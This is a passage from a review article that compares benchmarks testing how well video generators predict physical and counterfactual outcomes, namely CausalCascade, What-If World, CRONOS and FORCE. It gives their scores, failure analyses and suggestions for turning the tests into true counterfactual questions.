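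Li and colleagues also compared the generated videos of the 50 original scenes with the simulator's. The average overlap was 0.194 when motion only had to occur in the right place, and 0.043 when it also had to occur at the right moment.

Some drop is hard to avoid, because a ball that follows exactly the right path but lags by more than its own width gets full marks for place and almost none for time. Video length also matters, since the simulated runs average about 7.8 seconds and four of the nine models were set to produce only about five.

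But differences in timing explain only part of the low score. When the researchers shifted each generated video in time and changed its speed to find the best match, the score rose to 0.053. Letting some parts stretch more than others raised it to 0.063. Long chains of collisions can magnify small differences, so it would help to know how the simulator itself scores when the starting positions are changed very slightly.

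Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt helped the generators show the right events more than it helped them get the motion right. A language model with video tools and object-tracking software answered 872 questions about whether the right events occurred, in the right order and from the right causes. Its answers matched a person's on 89 of 100 sample questions. The average score on the questions rose from 0.193 with the basic prompt to 0.325 with the full description, while the overlap of motion in place and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067.

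### Where the failures begin

The researchers watched 90 generated videos, ten from each model, to find out what goes wrong first. All 90 departed from the simulated run at some point.

| First thing to go wrong | Videos |
|---|---|
| A necessary event is missing or wrong | 43 |
| Objects or scenery change shape, vanish, multiply or jump | 33 |
| An event happens, but not through the right cause | 8 |
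| Events happen in the wrong order | 4 |
| The scene ends in the wrong state | 2 |

The first two rows make up 84% of the videos. In more than half of the videos, something moved without a cause, and in 12 the generator skipped a necessary step, for example by toppling dominoes before anything touched them. The sample covers only four scenes, so the exact shares could differ for the rest.

This makes the low Effect scores less informative about causal reasoning. If the dominoes melt or never start falling, the video can't show whether the generator would have stopped the chain at the missing domino. A better test would score Effect only on scenes where the generator gets the original run roughly right, though few scenes might qualify at present.

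### What-If World: plausible videos with the wrong difference

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on pictures from real driving and robot-arm footage. Each of the 319 pairs has two text prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car creeps forward or accelerates as hard as it can. Neither prompt gives the outcome. Both videos usually start from the same frame, but for some changes, such as adding snow or a traffic cone, the researchers edited the picture.

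There is no footage of what would have happened under the other text, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether one car stopped in a shorter distance. Its answers matched people's on 82% of a sample of judgments, about as often as people agreed with each other.

The judge first checked whether each video followed its text, had plausible motion and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos in each pair, checking whether the actions differed as instructed, the motion diverged plausibly, the backgrounds matched and the outcomes differed in the right way. The table gives the percentage of checks passed.

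| Model | Access | Single videos, average | Pairs, average | Pairs, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | Closed | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | Closed | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Closed | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | Closed | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | Open | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 | Closed | 52.7 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Wan2.2-5B | Open | 46.1 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
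| HunyuanVideo1.5-8.3B | Open | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | Open | 34.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |

The outcome column is more informative than the average for pairs, because a generator that ignored the text and produced the same video twice would still average 25%. It would pass the background check every time and fail the other three. The four open models averaged 28%, only three points more.

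Judging videos one at a time can also give a misleading ranking. Seedance 2.0 ranked first on single videos but third on pairs. The motion in HunyuanVideo1.5's videos was plausible 64% of the time, but only 12% of its pairs diverged plausibly.

Cai and colleagues call this gap the contrastive bottleneck and stress that some failures are visible only in a comparison. Their figures suggest such failures are rare. In 314 of the 2,871 generated pairs, both videos passed all the single-video checks. The outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of these, or about 26 pairs. In nearly all the other pairs with a wrong outcome, at least one video had failed a check, though perhaps sometimes for an unrelated reason, such as an unsteady background.

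The generators did best when the text changed how hard or how far something moved, producing the right outcome in 40% of pairs. They did so in 14% of pairs when friction changed and 7% when an object's mass changed. Cai and colleagues suggest that generators respond to changes with striking visual effects but not to changes in properties that a picture doesn't show. Familiar wording may also contribute, since captions of ordinary videos probably mention hard braking much more often than low friction.

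### CRONOS: changes that should make little difference

A ball that rolls off a table should fall whether it is red or blue and wherever the camera is. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) tested whether video generators handle the same kind of event equally well when such details change. They used a game engine to make 2,025 realistic videos of objects falling, colliding or passing behind something.

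The researchers varied the camera's viewpoint, the setting, the object's colour and the type of object. Changing the viewpoint or colour doesn't affect the physics, but a new object can have a different mass and friction, and a new setting can have a higher table, so the details of the fall should change. The researchers therefore compared each generated video with simulated videos of the same scene.

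Their sensitivity score is the average difference in quality between videos that differ in one respect, divided by the average difference between repeated attempts at the same video. A score of 1 means that the change affects quality as much as trying again does. These are three of the results for falls:

| Model and input | Colour | Object | Setting | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super, five frames | 0.53 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
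| MiniMax-H3, one frame | 0.48 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| MAGI-1, one frame | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

Most models performed fairly well when the colour changed. The viewpoint results are more worrying, because moving the camera doesn't change the event. Begiristain and colleagues infer that the generators' predictions depend on how a scene looks from a particular angle.

However, sensitivity compares the quality of the videos, not the events they show. A generator that failed equally badly from every angle would get an excellent score. Two good videos could also show the ball landing in different places. A stricter test would reconstruct the ball's path in three dimensions from each video and check whether the paths match.

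Sensitivity therefore needs to be read alongside the success rate, the share of videos that pass every quality check. MiniMax-H3 had the highest success rate, at 36%, followed by Cosmos3-Super with five frames, at 30%. These newer models improved on the earlier results on Begiristain and colleagues' project page, where the best rate was 22%. In the only available comparison of model sizes, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 succeeded less often than the 2-billion-parameter version.

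The researchers also filmed similar events with real objects. The generators made the same kinds of mistakes on these as on the simulated events, but MiniMax-H3's success rate fell to 16%, and Cosmos3-Super's, with one frame, fell from 19% to 9%. These rates are rough because there were only about 45 real-world attempts per model, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that the gap between simulation and reality is small.

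CRONOS, like CausalCascade, has results only for open models. Begiristain and colleagues left out closed models so that others could reproduce the results. What-If World includes leading closed models, which did much better than the open ones, so the CausalCascade scores may understate what the best generators can do. But What-If World has another model judge the outcome, so it can't show how closely a closed model's video matches a known altered run.

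### Turning the pairs into counterfactual questions

None of the three tests gives the generator an observed outcome to infer anything from. The generator produces the first of its two videos itself, so that video isn't an observation. Even the five-frame version of CRONOS shows only the start of the scene that the generator has to continue.

This matters less than it might in CausalCascade, because the text gives the masses, friction and bounciness. All the relevant properties are known and the simulation has no randomness, so a perfect predictor would reach the same answer with or without the observed run, which means the test doesn't require abduction.

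CRONOS comes closer to having what a counterfactual test needs. It simulated each fall with low, medium and high bounciness, and scored the generated video against whichever simulation matched it best. This is fair for an interventional question, since a single frame doesn't reveal how bouncy a ball is. In a counterfactual version, the generator would get a video of one ball's whole fall, then the first frame of a scene where the same ball starts on a higher table. Only the simulation of the higher fall with the same bounciness would count as correct.

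The researchers could then replace the observed fall with that of a ball that looks the same but bounces less. The predicted bounce should shrink, even though the first frame of the altered scene is the same. CoPhy's comparison of models with and without the observed run serves a similar purpose. To be tested this way, a generator would have to accept a finished video and a new first frame together, which these three tests don't involve.

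CausalCascade would need similar changes. The text would have to leave out the masses, and the generator would have to see the original simulated run. The 1,469 variants with different masses would be useful as observed runs, because they start from identical pictures but can end differently. The researchers would then need to make a second change, such as moving a domino, and simulate the result for each mass.

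What-If World is much harder to convert. The original recordings continue past the chosen frame, so a generator could be given footage of what the car did next. But there is no recording of what would have happened if the driver had braked harder.

### FORCE: inferring a spring and then removing it

*FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026) describes a world model that does infer a hidden property from motion before changing it. It is a small research model, not a general video generator. In its simulated videos, four shapes move around a box, and invisible springs connect two pairs of them.

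The model watches 16 frames and estimates two numbers, α and β, for each pair of shapes. It then uses them to calculate the force that pulls the pair together:

force = α × distance − β

The force is zero at a distance of β/α, which is the spring's natural length. If α is 2 and β is 0.6, that length is 0.3 times the width of the box. Setting both numbers to zero removes the spring, and raising β to 0.8 increases the natural length to 0.4. The model can also give a spring the natural length of another one, or copy a spring to a pair that had none. It keeps the edited numbers throughout its rollout. When the researchers had it re-estimate them at every step, the effects of the edits faded.

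Sood and Lee score how an edit changes the predicted positions, because ordinary prediction errors are often much larger than the effect of the edit. They subtract the model's unedited prediction from its edited one, do the same for the simulator, and compare the directions of the two differences. A score of 1 means every object shifted in the right direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated on average. The score does not depend on the size of the shift.

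| Edit | From video | From exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Change its length | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Transfer a length from another spring | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Add a spring | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The highest score from video, for changes of length, is the least impressive because a simple rule can achieve most of it. On the clips used during development, a rule that pushes the two shapes in the likely direction scored 0.29 for these changes, compared with 0.37 for the model. The same rule scored about zero for the other edits.

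The main difficulty is locating the objects. When Sood and Lee added random errors to exact positions, the predictions became worse than assuming no forces once the errors exceeded about 1.7 pixels. The positions the model gets from video are off by about 3.8 pixels. These errors affect velocity most because it depends on small differences between positions. The velocity estimate at the start of the prediction is typically off by 65%. In a diagnostic test of removing springs, giving the model information about which pairs were connected raised its score from 0.20 to 0.25, and adding the true velocities raised it to 0.38.

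The model carries out a form of abduction, but it receives no frames from after the moment of the edit. The task is therefore closer to "What if this spring broke now?" than to "What would have happened if it had broken then?" To make the task counterfactual, the researchers could give the model the rest of the observed run and then have it replay the same stretch without the spring. The extra frames might also help with the model's main weakness, because positions recorded both before and after a moment usually give a better estimate of velocity at that moment.

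The method would need more substantial changes to handle the collisions in most of the other benchmarks, because it assumes a lasting force between two objects, and colliding balls affect each other only briefly. It also updates positions and velocities with the same rule as the simulator, so the model had to learn the springs but not the basic laws of motion.
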